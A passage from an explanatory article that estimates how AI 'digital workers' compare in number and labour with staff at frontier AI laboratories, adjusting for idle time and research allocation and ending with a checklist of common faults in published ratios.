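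Both discounts are only illustrations, and the allocation share in particular could change quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If the share of agents doing research grew that fast, it would go from 1% to 10% in a little over three months. The share can't exceed 100%, so such growth can't last long, but a figure measured in spring may be badly out of date by autumn.

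The estimate of 7 million digital workers already excludes some idle time, so applying the full 30% would discount it too much. Applying only the 10% allocation share reduces their labour from 93% of the human researchers' labour to 9%.

Some ratios remain large after all these adjustments. There are 14,500 to 75,000 full-time AI workers for each member of staff at the frontier laboratories, and the two discounts reduce that to between 430 and 2,200. Counting only the 20 to 30% of the world's computing power that the laboratories use reduces it further, to between 90 and 670. Even if that were halved to account for work that people have to correct, the AIs would still greatly outnumber the staff.

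### A checklist for published comparisons

| Fault | How to recognise it | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched scope | AIs on the world's chips, but people in one country or company | Too high; too low if one company's AIs face the whole world's workers |
| Hours counted twice | A figure already in working days, multiplied again for running all night | Too high, about threefold |
| Hours not counted | Running instances divided by a headcount | Too low, by up to 4.4-fold |
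| Whole AI population assigned to one task | Every instance does research, and none serves customers | Too high, tenfold if the true share is 10% |
| Undefined human group | "Knowledge workers" with no definition or source | Too high or too low, by about fivefold |

A single comparison can have several of these faults, and they may partly cancel. Epoch AI's ratio of 700 digital workers to each laboratory employee compares one company's AIs with the staff of all the frontier laboratories and leaves out the AIs' work on weekends and holidays, both of which make the ratio too low. But it also assumes that every digital worker does AI research, which greatly inflates it. Giving research only 6% of OpenAI's computing power reduced the ratio to about 95, and adding weekends and holidays brings it up to about 140.
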